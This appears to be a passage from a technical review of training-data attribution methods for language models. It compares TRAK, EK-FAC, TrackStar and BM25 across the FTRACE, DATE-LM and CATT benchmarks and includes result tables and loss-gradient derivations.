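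Park and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some labels may be wrong, though they doubt that this alone could explain such a large difference. The model may also combine facts. Neither "The largest pyramid is in Giza" nor "Giza is a city in Egypt" counts as support for the answer to "Which country is home to the largest pyramid?", but a model that learned both could work it out. Or the model may learn a pattern from sentences about something else. For example, "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean.

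The TRAK paper concludes that TRAK's low MRR is the fault of the benchmark, not the method. This is fair if the aim is to find what caused an answer, but BM25's results are still better for finding evidence that the answer is true.

### The 2026 repeat

Yu and colleagues repeated the test with a model of the same size and a stricter design. They chose 50 facts that their model could already state halfway through fine-tuning, to rule out lucky guesses at the end. The benchmark labels 11,522 examples as supporting these facts.

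Each method ranked all 1.56 million training examples for each fact. Yu and colleagues then cycled through the facts, deleting the next example on each fact's list until they had deleted 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 examples. They could therefore compare the methods after deleting the same number of examples for each, whereas the 2023 test had deleted far fewer labelled examples than examples chosen by TRAK or BM25.

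Yu and colleagues also retrained eight control models with nothing deleted, and measured each drop from the control with the same seed. The controls answered only 86% of the queries on average, because a new random seed changes which facts the model gets right. Park and colleagues had assumed that a model retrained on the full data would answer every query. If their models varied as much as these controls, retraining alone could account for all of the 10% and 12% drops, and TRAK's 34% drop would shrink to about 20%.

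The repeat tested a plain dot product of gradients, TRAK, and EK-FAC, which approximates the influence function by simplifying the Hessian layer by layer. Yu and colleagues changed the loss for the training texts to the negative log-odds, so that a token's gradient no longer shrinks as the model becomes confident about it. For TRAK, this meant dropping the factor 1 − *p<sub>z</sub>*. They also scored each text by the average score of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of the sum over all its tokens. Their version of TRAK cannot do this because it doesn't score tokens separately.

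The table gives the drop in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points, with one standard error. The last two columns are for the largest budget and show how many of the labelled examples were deleted and how far accuracy fell on other facts with the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces.

| Method | 2,000 deleted | 5,000 deleted | 11,522 deleted | Labelled examples deleted | Drop on related facts |
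|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 9 ± 3 | 10 ± 2 | 8 ± 2 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, new loss | 13 ± 3 | 28 ± 2 | 40 ± 4 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 ± 1 | 25 ± 2 | 30 ± 2 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, new loss | 18 ± 2 | 28 ± 2 | 44 ± 2 | 27% | 15.3 |
| EK-FAC, both changes | 20 ± 3 | 32 ± 3 | 46 ± 3 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Dot product, as published | 3 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 7 ± 3 | 8% | 3.1 |
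| Dot product, new loss | 8 ± 2 | 22 ± 2 | 22 ± 3 | 17% | 8.4 |
| Dot product, both changes | 11 ± 1 | 16 ± 2 | 23 ± 2 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 3 ± 1 | 5 ± 1 | 15 ± 5 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Benchmark labels | 4 | 4 ± 4 | 9 ± 3 | 100% | 1.1 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the new loss. At the largest budget it raised TRAK's drop from 8 to 40 points, while scoring only the top ten tokens added 2 points for EK-FAC and 1 for the dot product. The result for TRAK is odd because dropping the factor 1 − *p<sub>z</sub>* had lowered the correlation of the predictions from 0.50 to 0.39 in the image tests by Park and colleagues, so the best setting can evidently depend on the task.

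BM25's drop rose from 3 to 5 to 15 points as the budget grew. These figures are less certain than the others because Yu and colleagues retrained only two models at each of the smaller budgets and three at the largest. BM25 is clearly behind the improved versions of TRAK and EK-FAC, but its 15 ± 5 is not clearly different from the improved dot product's 23 ± 2.

In the repeat, deleting the labelled examples again did little damage, but the published version of TRAK did much worse than in 2023. Its drop of 8 points was no larger than BM25's. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues computed TRAK's scores from a single model, whereas Park and colleagues averaged over ten. The smaller budget may also have contributed.

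The drops in accuracy on related facts support the idea that models learn patterns as well as individual facts. Deleting the texts chosen by the improved gradient-based methods lowered accuracy on related facts by 8 to 15 points, but deleting any method's choices changed accuracy on facts with other relations by at most 4 points. The model therefore seems to have learned from some of the deleted texts what kind of answer a relation needs. These texts influence the answer, but deleting them is a poor way to remove one fact without affecting others. Deleting the labelled examples had a smaller but more specific effect, lowering accuracy by 9 points on the chosen facts and about 1 point on related ones.

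All of these results depend on 50 facts. The standard errors measure variation between retrained models, not how much the results would change with other facts. Each fact is worth 2 points, so another sample of 50 could easily change the larger drops by several points.

### What the model already knew from pretraining

Akyürek and colleagues note that all these models were pretrained on Wikipedia. Deleting a sentence from the fine-tuning data does not undo that, so the test measures what fine-tuning on the abstracts added, which may be quite different from how the model first learned the fact.

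In the 2026 test, models retrained without any of the labelled examples still answered about three-quarters of the queries. The examples may have mattered so little mainly because the models had partly learned the answers in pretraining and the other fine-tuning texts gave them enough practice at filling gaps. The models could also have combined facts or guessed from patterns, and the removal test can't distinguish between these explanations.

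Deleting texts from the pretraining data itself gave a clearer result. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305 GB collection of web text, and then trained another from scratch without some of the documents. They sampled trivia questions and deleted every document that mentioned both the main subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they would delete every document that mentions both Dante and Florence.

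The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many such documents. Both models did badly on questions with few, so accuracy had little room to fall. This suggests that texts about a fact matter a great deal when the model has had no earlier training.

However, the experiment was too coarse to test a tracing method. It removed about 30% of C4. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 matching documents, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Training on less data also made the second model slightly worse overall.

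Another way to avoid the problem is to fine-tune on false facts that the model is unlikely to have learned in pretraining. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing methods, includes training examples made false by changes such as replacing "Italy" with "Canada". It deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered entity and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often when gradient-based and similar attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler baselines had.

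## Small test collections that vary overlap, repetition and distractors

On FTRACE, BM25 did better than the gradient-based method on real facts but worse on invented ones. The two datasets differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show why the order reversed. Researchers later looked for the cause with two benchmarks that use collections of no more than a few thousand texts. One changes the answers in the training texts, and the other varies repetition and distractors.

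### Swapping the answers in DATE-LM

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues ran the same methods on two collections. The first is a cut-down version of FTRACE with 6,708 training texts. It covers 285 facts, with ten supporting texts for each, and 5,000 of its texts are irrelevant. A fact is used as a query for a model only if that model, once fine-tuned, states it in all five test runs, which leaves few queries. The *ftrace* data card lists 30 for Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters.

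The labels are as loose as those in the original. The card's example is a sentence about the countries where people speak Berber languages, with "Algeria" blanked out. Its label lists fifteen facts, written in codes from the Wikidata database. Fourteen of them record that one of these countries borders another, which the sentence does not state.

The second collection has 5,473 training texts, each a short prompt with an answer. Jiao and colleagues picked 20 answers, such as "Italy", and replaced each one with a wrong answer in half of its training texts. For example, replacing "Italy" with "Canada" produced a text in which caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. They then gave the model prompts held out of training, such as "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in", for which the true answer is Italy. If the model answered "Canada" in all five runs, they used the prompt as a query,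 and the texts to find were those in which "Canada" had replaced "Italy".

The swap is meant to make word matching less useful, since the cheese text and the Ferrero query share little except "Canada". But it also makes the task closer to a test of influence. No training text states that Ferrero died in Canada, so none supports that claim in the sense used for FTRACE. The labelled texts instead taught the model to answer "Canada" where "Italy" is right.

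The table gives the results for Pythia-1B. LESS is a variant of the gradient cosine that accounts for how the training algorithm scales its steps.

| Method | FTRACE-style: MRR | FTRACE-style: Recall@50 | Swapped: MRR | Swapped: Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.680 | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.305 |
| Embeddings | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.790 | 0.376 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.768 | 0.466 |
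| Gradient cosine | 0.350 | 0.226 | 0.836 | 0.493 |
| LESS | 0.273 | 0.174 | 0.772 | 0.500 |
| EK-FAC | 0.197 | 0.132 | 0.766 | 0.465 |

BM25 has nearly twice the MRR of the gradient cosine on the first collection and a slightly lower one on the second. The second gap is only 0.065, which could come from about four queries, since the data card for the swapped set, *Counterfact*, lists 66 queries for this model. However, the gradient cosine also beat BM25 on the swapped set with two Llama models, by 0.839 to 0.683 with the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.970 to 0.826 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

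Jiao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the broken word overlap. The MRR scores for Pythia-1B don't fit this explanation well, because BM25's score rose from 0.680 to 0.771. The order changed because the gradient cosine improved much more. BM25's Recall@50 fell sharply, but the two recall figures are hard to compare. The first collection has ten supporting texts per fact, while a rough calculation from the second collection's size gives about 60 swapped texts per answer, too many for the top 50 to include them all.

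The collections also differ in the source of their facts and in format. One uses long sentences with a gap, and the other uses short prompts that end with the answer. Short texts may suit gradient-based methods because they contain few words unrelated to the fact. The experiment shows that a small collection can favor either kind of method, but it doesn't isolate word overlap as the reason.

Retraining gave more consistent results. On the FTRACE-style set, Jiao and colleagues removed the ten texts that a method ranked highest and retrained the model. Pythia-1B answered 49% of the queries correctly when BM25's top ten were removed, but only 37% when LESS's were removed, even though LESS was much worse at finding the supporting texts.

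On the swapped set, they removed ten texts per answer. The retrained Pythia-1B gave the false answer to 18% of the queries when BM25 had selected the texts and to 13% when the gradient cosine had, a difference of three or four queries. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 27% and 1%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The plain dot product did worse than BM25 on that model, at 33%.

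All these rates started at 100% because the original model had answered every query falsely in all five runs. The comparison has no control model retrained on the full set, so some of the fall may come from retraining alone.

### Changing one property at a time in CATT

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) because earlier benchmarks changed too many things at once. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. They varied the number of facts, the number of documents per fact and whether distractors were present. For each setting, they trained three models, each with the documents in a different order.

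In the main task, each fact is about an imaginary function that returns the same value for every input. The function names and values are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary, written here in the form f7 and v7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. A document about f7 might show that the function returns v7 for −91 and 648.

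The queries look different from the documents. A typical query is "The output of f7(67) is", and the correct answer is v7. No document about f7 contains the phrase "the output of" or uses an input from 1 to 100, so the model can't answer by repeating a sentence it has seen. It still answered every query correctly when there were at least five documents per fact, and 89% of queries when there was only one.

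The distractors copy the query's format. Each is a single line such as "The output of g7(31) is v7", where g7 is another new function. There is one distractor for every document.

The score is Recall@N, where N is the number of documents per fact. If 50 documents teach the model about f7, Recall@50 is the share of those 50 that rank in the top 50. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The table gives the results with 50 facts.

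| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No distractors* | | | | | |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per text | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per text | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| *With distractors* | | | | | |
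| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| EK-FAC | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per text | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both TRAK and EK-FAC do worse when more documents repeat the same fact. TRAK's score falls from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty, and EK-FAC's falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of TRAK's drop occurs because the standard version compresses each gradient from 130 million numbers to 4,000. With 126,976 numbers per gradient, TRAK still finds half of the documents when there are fifty per fact, and it does better than EK-FAC at every level of repetition.

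The design doesn't fully isolate repetition either. As N grows from 1 to 50, the candidate pool grows from 50 texts to 2,500. Training always takes about 1,000 steps, so the model trains on each document 200 times when N is 1 and four times when N is 50. Any of these changes could contribute to the drop. A larger pool alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause it, at least up to 100 texts. With one document per fact, TRAK scored 0.74 with 25 facts, 0.88 with 50 and 0.90 with 100.

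Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters much less than repetition or distractors, which is true of most methods but not EK-FAC. With ten documents per fact, going from 25 facts to 100 lowered TRAK's recall from 0.32 to 0.16 and left the dot product's recall almost unchanged. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 with 50 facts to 0.22 with 100, a larger drop than repetition caused.

In a second task, the model learns rules for sending objects to one of two queues. For example, luggage with a red strap goes to Birch and other luggage goes to Cedar, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. The queries describe new combinations of properties and use different nouns, such as "valise" instead of "suitcase". No gradient-based method scored above 0.32 on the standard form of this task, while BM25 scored 1.00 throughout.

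BM25's perfect scores are weak evidence of how it would do on ordinary text. Every document about f7 contains the token "f7", and the documents for a rule share the rule's property words with the query. BM25 works best when a rare word appears in the query and in all the right documents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for datasets in which matching words is not a reliable shortcut.

A distractor that keeps the name but leaves out the fact would be harder for BM25. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a collection with such distractors from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Each article has paraphrases that keep the facts, and "anti-documents" that keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions. Li and colleagues compared text search, trained ranking models and a method based on internal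 states. They did not test gradient-based methods, so the effect of such distractors on those methods is still unknown.

### Why the distractors win

Document length and other factors may explain the distractor results, so these results don't prove that gradient-based methods match surface wording. A fact document has about 240 tokens and a distractor about 12. The standard score averages over a document's tokens, which favors short texts in which most tokens relate to the query.

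Suppose, for example, that ten tokens in a 240-token document score 6 each and the rest score 0. The document's average is 60/240 = 0.25. A 12-token distractor in which every token scores 0.5 has a higher average, although the document's best tokens score far higher. If the scores were summed, the document would get 60 and the distractor 6. Summing token scores instead of averaging them raises EK-FAC's average recall with distractors from 0.06 to 0.44.

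TRAK has a more specific problem, because its factor 1 − *p<sub>z</sub>* lowers the scores of documents that the model predicts well. The model has nearly memorized the fact documents, so their factor is 0.007 to 0.009. It predicts the distractors less well, so their factor is 0.17 to 0.20. This gives a distractor about twenty times the weight of a fact document, and TRAK ranks a distractor first for every query. Dropping the factor raises recall from 0.01 to 0.85 at N = 1, but recall stays at zero at N = 50.

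Yu and colleagues treat the distractors as irrelevant because they describe another function, but the distractors may still influence the model's answer. The distractor for f7 has the same format and ends in v7, the correct answer to the query, so training on it could well make the model more likely to answer v7. If it does, a method that ranks this distractor highly is not simply wrong, even though the distractor gives no support for the fact.

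### A few relevant tokens among hundreds

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to what they call dilution, in which only a few tokens of a document carry the evidence for a fact and the scores of all the other tokens obscure it.

They can check this because most gradient scores can be split into token scores. The gradient of a document's loss is an average of contributions from its token positions, so its dot product with the query's gradient is an average of token scores. A token's score also depends on the text around it, so it does not exactly equal the effect of deleting that token.

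The dot product ranked one document about a sorting rule 1,499th out of 1,500, although the model learned that rule from it. The document's highest-scoring tokens were the names of objects, which have no bearing on the answer. The words for the correct queue scored low because the model already predicted them well. This token-level saturation follows from cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

For one token, the cross-entropy loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token. The alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Both depend on the model's parameters only through *p*, so the chain rule gives

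$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

$$\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\left(\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}\right)\nabla p=-\frac{1}{p\,(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

Multiplying the second gradient by 1 − *p* gives the first, which is the relation behind saturation. This does not yet show that the log-odds gradient stays large, because ∇*p* itself shrinks as *p* approaches 1. For that, we need to look at how the model computes *p*. It gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *s<sub>i</sub>* and turns the scores into probabilities:

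$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If *y* is the correct token, so that *p* = *p<sub>y</sub>*, the negative log-odds can be written as

$$-\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-s_y+\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s_j}$$

Its derivative is −1 with respect to the correct token's score and *p<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *p*) with respect to any other token's score. The derivatives for the other tokens add up to 1, so the gradient vector has a length between 1 and √2, however confident the model is. The gradient of cross-entropy is this vector multiplied by 1 − *p*, so its length goes to zero as *p* approaches 1.

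Within a document, the factor sets how much weight each token gets. If the model gives the answer token a probability of 0.99 and an arbitrary object name a probability of 0.2, cross-entropy multiplies their gradients by 0.01 and 0.8, so the object name gets eighty times the weight of the answer. With the log-odds loss, both factors are 1, and the rule document moved from 1,499th place to 12th.

The pattern holds more widely for the dot product. In the function task without distractors, answer tokens under the log-odds loss appeared among a document's ten highest-scoring positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance, compared with only 0.2 to 1.3 times under cross-entropy.

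### Changing the loss and keeping the top tokens

Yu and colleagues therefore made the same two changes as in their removal test, using the log-odds loss and averaging only the scores of each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. The table shows how these changes affected recall for two methods, averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact.

| Method and task | Standard score | Top ten tokens only | New loss only | Both |
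|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Dot product, functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Dot product, sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, functions | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, functions with distractors | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, sorting rules | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across six gradient-based methods and all three tasks, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The dot product gained the most, and TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues use to search millions of texts, gained the least.

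The results support only part of the dilution account. Without distractors, changing the loss alone raises the dot product from 0.07 to 0.99, even though the score still averages over every token. The irrelevant tokens therefore have little effect there once the relevant ones have their full weight. With distractors, the dot product needs both the loss change and the selection of top tokens, but length explains much of this. Summing the log-odds token scores instead of averaging them gives 0.85 without selecting top tokens.

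TrackStar's recall on the task with distractors remained low, at 0.13, after both changes. TrackStar scales each document's gradient to unit length, which may again give short texts an advantage, though Yu and colleagues have not tested this. The sorting rules also remain hard for gradient-based methods. The best of them, EK-FAC, scores 0.55, far below BM25's 1.00, so something other than the loss and the averaging must be limiting their scores.

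In the removal test on real facts from FTRACE-TREX, the new loss produced most of the gain and selecting the top tokens added little. The best number of tokens to keep probably depends on the text, and a real corpus has no labels for tuning it.

### Larger pools and facts from pretraining

The largest pool in CATT's main experiments has 5,000 texts. A method that finds all the right documents among 5,000 may still rank thousands of others above them in a pool of millions. Testing this would be slow. On one A100 GPU, computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores, with both losses and with token scores, took about 7.7 hours per 1,000 documents for 200 queries. At that rate, a million documents would take more than ten months.

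Changing the loss adds almost nothing to the computation and storage a large search needs, but selecting the top tokens could add a lot. A search over a whole corpus usually stores one compressed gradient per text and compares it with each new query. Because the ten highest-scoring tokens are different for each query, the search would have to either store a gradient for every token or go back to the texts. For documents like those in CATT, storing one for every token means about 240 times as many gradients.

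Both benchmarks also study facts that a model learned during brief fine-tuning. In CATT's main setting of 50 facts, the model trained on each document at least four times. Fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters and the embeddings of the new tokens. It also damaged the model, whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after training on the functions and to 19.7% with distractors. In pretraining, a model may see a fact in hundreds of texts scattered over a long period and mixed with hints and near-duplicates, and its parameters keep changing long after it has learned the fact. A correction that works on the final state of a freshly fine-tuned model may not recover texts seen much earlier in training.

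## From 300 distractors to 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences

The benchmarks so far have small candidate pools and trace facts that a model learned during brief fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) instead pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, without fine-tuning, and had each method rank all 19.6 million sentences from the Wikipedia abstracts in TREx.

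They also tested their own copy of TRAK in both settings. With about 300 distractors per fact, its MRR was 0.401, close to the 0.42 that Park and colleagues had reported. Among the 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001, and it placed a supporting sentence in the top ten for only about five of the 5,415 queries (0.1%). A random order would have an MRR of about 0.000002, so TRAK still did better than chance, but not well enough to be useful for finding a source.

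### What differed between the two runs

The number of distractors is the obvious explanation for the fall, but other things probably changed too. Chang and colleagues describe the small run in one sentence, as a replication of the earlier setting. Neither their paper nor its appendix specifies the model, the fine-tuning or the queries behind the 0.401, so there is no record that any of these stayed the same. If they followed the earlier setting closely, the differences were large:

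| | Small setting, as in 2023 | 19.6 million sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model | mT5-small, 300 million parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Training | Fine-tuned on the candidate texts | Pretrained on C4 only |
| Models averaged by TRAK | 10 | 1 |
| Facts | Learned during fine-tuning | Sampled by how often they occur in C4 |
| Supporting texts per fact | 83 masked examples, on the benchmark's average | 2.5 sentences on average |
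| Part of each text that the loss covers | The hidden name | Every token |

Some of these changes would lower MRR even with the same distractors. For example, when a fact has two or three supporting sentences instead of dozens, one of them is less likely to rank near the top.

The queries also differ. Chang and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 facts from each of six frequency bands, ranging from facts whose two names occur together in fewer than ten C4 passages to those whose names do so in up to a million. They used each query to search for texts behind the true answer, even when the model gives a different answer, as it does for 1,592 of the 5,415 facts. For those facts, the test can't show where the model learned the true answer, because the model doesn't give it.

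The sentences aren't the model's training data either. Web pages in C4 may repeat many of them, but the test doesn't check this. So a high gradient score for a sentence doesn't show that the model learned the fact from it.

### How TrackStar scores a sentence

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar for searches of this size. It is a gradient cosine with extra corrections. For a text *z*, it first computes a short list of numbers *G(z)*, then compares this list with the query's:

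$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

$$\text{TrackStar}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

The first formula is easiest to follow from right to left, the order used in the blog post *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*.

TrackStar starts with the loss gradient at the end of pretraining. For a candidate sentence, the loss covers every token. For a query, it covers only the answer, so the gradient describes how to make "USA" more likely after the prompt, not how to make the prompt itself more likely. TrackStar excludes the token embeddings, the layer that gave the best results in the original FTRACE test, and uses all the model's other parameters.

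The next step divides each entry of the gradient by √*V*, where *V* estimates the average squared gradient of each parameter. Adafactor, the algorithm that trained these models, already keeps such an estimate. Without this step, a few parameters that have large gradients for almost every text can determine the ranking. Suppose √*V* is 10 for one parameter and 1 for another, and the query's gradient is (10, 1). A sentence with gradient (10, −1) has a cosine of 0.98 with the query, and a sentence with gradient (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.93. After the division, the query becomes (1, 1) and the sentences become (1, −1) and (0.2, 1). Their cosines are 0 and 0.83, so the second sentence ranks higher.

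*P* is a random projection that shortens the gradient from about 8 billion numbers to 65,536. An ordinary projection would need a matrix with some 500 trillion entries. TrackStar avoids this by keeping the gradients in tables and multiplying each table by a small random matrix on either side:

$$W\;\rightarrow\;P_0\,W\,P_1^{\top}$$

It groups the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four and separates two kinds of weights within each block, which gives 16 tables. Each table shrinks to 64 × 64, or 4,096 numbers, for a total of 65,536. Because the random matrices don't depend on the query, one pass over the sentences is enough for all later searches.

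*R* takes the place of the Hessian. Like the matrix in TRAK, it captures which directions are common among the compressed gradients, and multiplying by *R*<sup>−1/2</sup> gives those directions less weight. Applying *R*<sup>−1/2</sup> to both the text and the query gives the same dot product as applying *R*<sup>−1</sup> to one of them. To save computation, TrackStar calculates *R* separately for each of the 16 tables and ignores connections between them.

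Even with this correction, Chang and colleagues found that many searches returned sentences that mostly imitated the prompt's template. A sentence about the location of some other college, for instance, shares a lot with "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They therefore mixed two versions of the matrix, one from the candidate sentences and one from the queries:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{sentences}}$$

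Directions that many queries share, such as those for the template's wording, are large in *R*<sub>queries</sub>, so the mixture reduces their weight. Using *R*<sub>queries</sub> alone would give too much weight to directions that are rare among the queries. This test uses *λ* = 0.90, chosen to reduce the weight of roughly the 1,000 directions most typical of the task.

The final step divides by the lengths of both lists, which turns the dot product into a cosine.

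### Measuring influence with one more training step

To measure influence, Chang and colleagues use the tail-patch score, the average change in the answer's probability after one extra training step on each of the ten highest-ranked sentences. Each step starts again from the finished model and keeps the pretraining settings. If *a<sub>q</sub>* is the right answer to query *q*, the score is:

$$\text{tail-patch}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left[\,p_{\theta_{q,i}}(a_q)-p_{\theta}(a_q)\right]$$

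Here *Q* is the set of queries, *θ* is the finished model and *θ<sub>q,i</sub>* is the model after the extra step on the *i*-th sentence. A score of +0.90% means the answer's probability rose by 0.9 percentage points on average, for example from 20% to 20.9%. Scoring one method takes 54,150 separate training steps, which is far less computation than pretraining the model again.

There is some evidence that the tail-patch score agrees with retraining. *LoRIF* compared it with a test of how well each tracing method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data. The two measures agreed closely across methods, except for one that compares internal states. Berdoz and colleagues used retraining to check BM25, Gecko, TrackStar and their own method, and they consider the tail-patch score a valid substitute, but they tested only four generated sentences. Both studies trained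 on all the retrieved texts in a single step, whereas Chang and colleagues took a separate step for each text.

The score may favor gradient-based methods over BM25, because they choose sentences using gradients from the same finished model that then takes the extra training step. Even so, a plain dot product of gradients scored lower than BM25, and the sentences TRAK chose made the right answers slightly less likely.

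### Results for the 8-billion-parameter model

The table shows the results for all 5,415 queries. Recall@10 is the share of queries with at least one supporting sentence in the top ten. The rows between TRAK and TrackStar leave out some of TrackStar's corrections. "Ordinary *R*" means the matrix computed from the candidate sentences alone.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
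| Labelled supporting sentences | – | – | +0.52% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| Gecko embeddings | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
| Cosine, ordinary *R* | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85% |
| Cosine, √*V* | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% |
| Cosine, √*V* and ordinary *R* | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
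| TrackStar (cosine, √*V* and mixed *R*) | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |

Dividing by the gradients' lengths raised MRR the most, from 0.064 to 0.266. Adding either √*V* or the ordinary *R* raised it to about 0.3, and adding both was no better, which makes sense because each reduces the weight of directions in which gradients are usually large. Using the mixed *R* then raised MRR to 0.365.

The last improvement requires a set of similar queries, because Chang and colleagues computed part of *R* from the test queries. They used no labels of supporting sentences, but someone tracing a single fact would first have to write other prompts of the same kind. Without them, the relevant score is 0.295, obtained with the ordinary *R*.

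TrackStar is still far behind BM25 and Gecko at finding supporting sentences. In their conference slides, Chang and colleagues match the cosine with √*V* to the gradient-based method from the original FTRACE test. As the upper-bound argument implied, this method loses to BM25 in a full search, scoring 0.300 against BM25's 0.592, though with a different model and different queries from the original test.

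The labels may slightly exaggerate BM25's lead. If TREx records a fact somewhere in an abstract, Chang and colleagues count any sentence in that abstract that contains both names as supporting. A sentence that refers to its subject as "she" usually doesn't count, even if it states the fact. They acknowledge that counting every sentence with both names slightly favors word matching, but say the labels would otherwise miss many supporting sentences.

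Gecko's lead over BM25 depends on the wording of the prompts. With two other sets of prompts, BM25 had the higher MRR, by 0.617 to 0.593 and by 0.603 to 0.579. TrackStar was well behind both methods, at 0.331 and 0.299.

Compression may also lower TrackStar's scores. For models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, the scores had begun to level off when each text was compressed to 65,536 numbers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they were still rising at that size, but Chang and colleagues stopped there because of memory limits.

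### The most influential sentences are often not the supporting ones

The methods rank very differently on influence. TrackStar's sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points, more than twice as much as BM25's and nearly three times as much as Gecko's. The plain dot product also did slightly better than Gecko (0.35 against 0.31), although it found a supporting sentence for only 11% of queries, compared with 79% for Gecko.

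The labelled sentences scored only 0.52. Most facts have fewer than ten labelled sentences, so an average over ten results may not be a fair comparison. But the gap remains when only the first result from each method is counted: 1.90 for TrackStar, 0.94 for Gecko, 0.89 for the labelled sentences and 0.81 for BM25. It also remains with the other two sets of prompts.

The corrections affect influence and support differently. The ordinary *R* raised the cosine's tail-patch score more than √*V* did, but gave a slightly lower MRR. The mixed *R* added 0.07 to MRR but only 0.03 points to the tail-patch score, so it mainly helps find sentences that state the fact.

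Dividing by the gradient's length nearly doubled the tail-patch score, from 0.35 to 0.65. This may seem odd, because a sentence with a large gradient changes the model a lot and the score has no penalty for side effects. Chang and colleagues conclude that the division removes noise from the ranking.

Results also depend on whether the model already gives the right answer:

| Sentences chosen by | Tail-patch, model is right | Tail-patch, model is wrong |
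|---|---|---|
| Labels | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25 | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| Gecko | +0.21% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |

Every method scores higher on facts that the model gets wrong, because there is more room for the probability to rise. The labelled sentences gain the most, going from less than half of TrackStar's effect when the model is right to over three-quarters when it is wrong. This may be because a plain statement of a fact teaches the model little if it already answers correctly, while other texts can still make the answer more likely in other ways.

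TrackStar finds supporting sentences more often in larger models and later in pretraining. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on texts that state the facts. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from MRR, because the gradients of a better model may distinguish people and places more clearly. This would improve the search even if the model had learned its facts in the same way.

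### Why TRAK failed

Chang and colleagues think TRAK failed mostly because it doesn't divide by the gradients' lengths and because of how it handles texts with many tokens.

TRAK uses gradients of the log-odds, which it converts to an effect on the ordinary loss with the factor 1 − *p*. For a text with several tokens, the correct conversion multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own factor. TRAK instead adds up the gradients first and multiplies the total by a single average factor. If *g<sub>t</sub>* is the gradient of the negative log-odds for token *t*, and *p̄* is the average probability of the text's tokens, the two calculations are:

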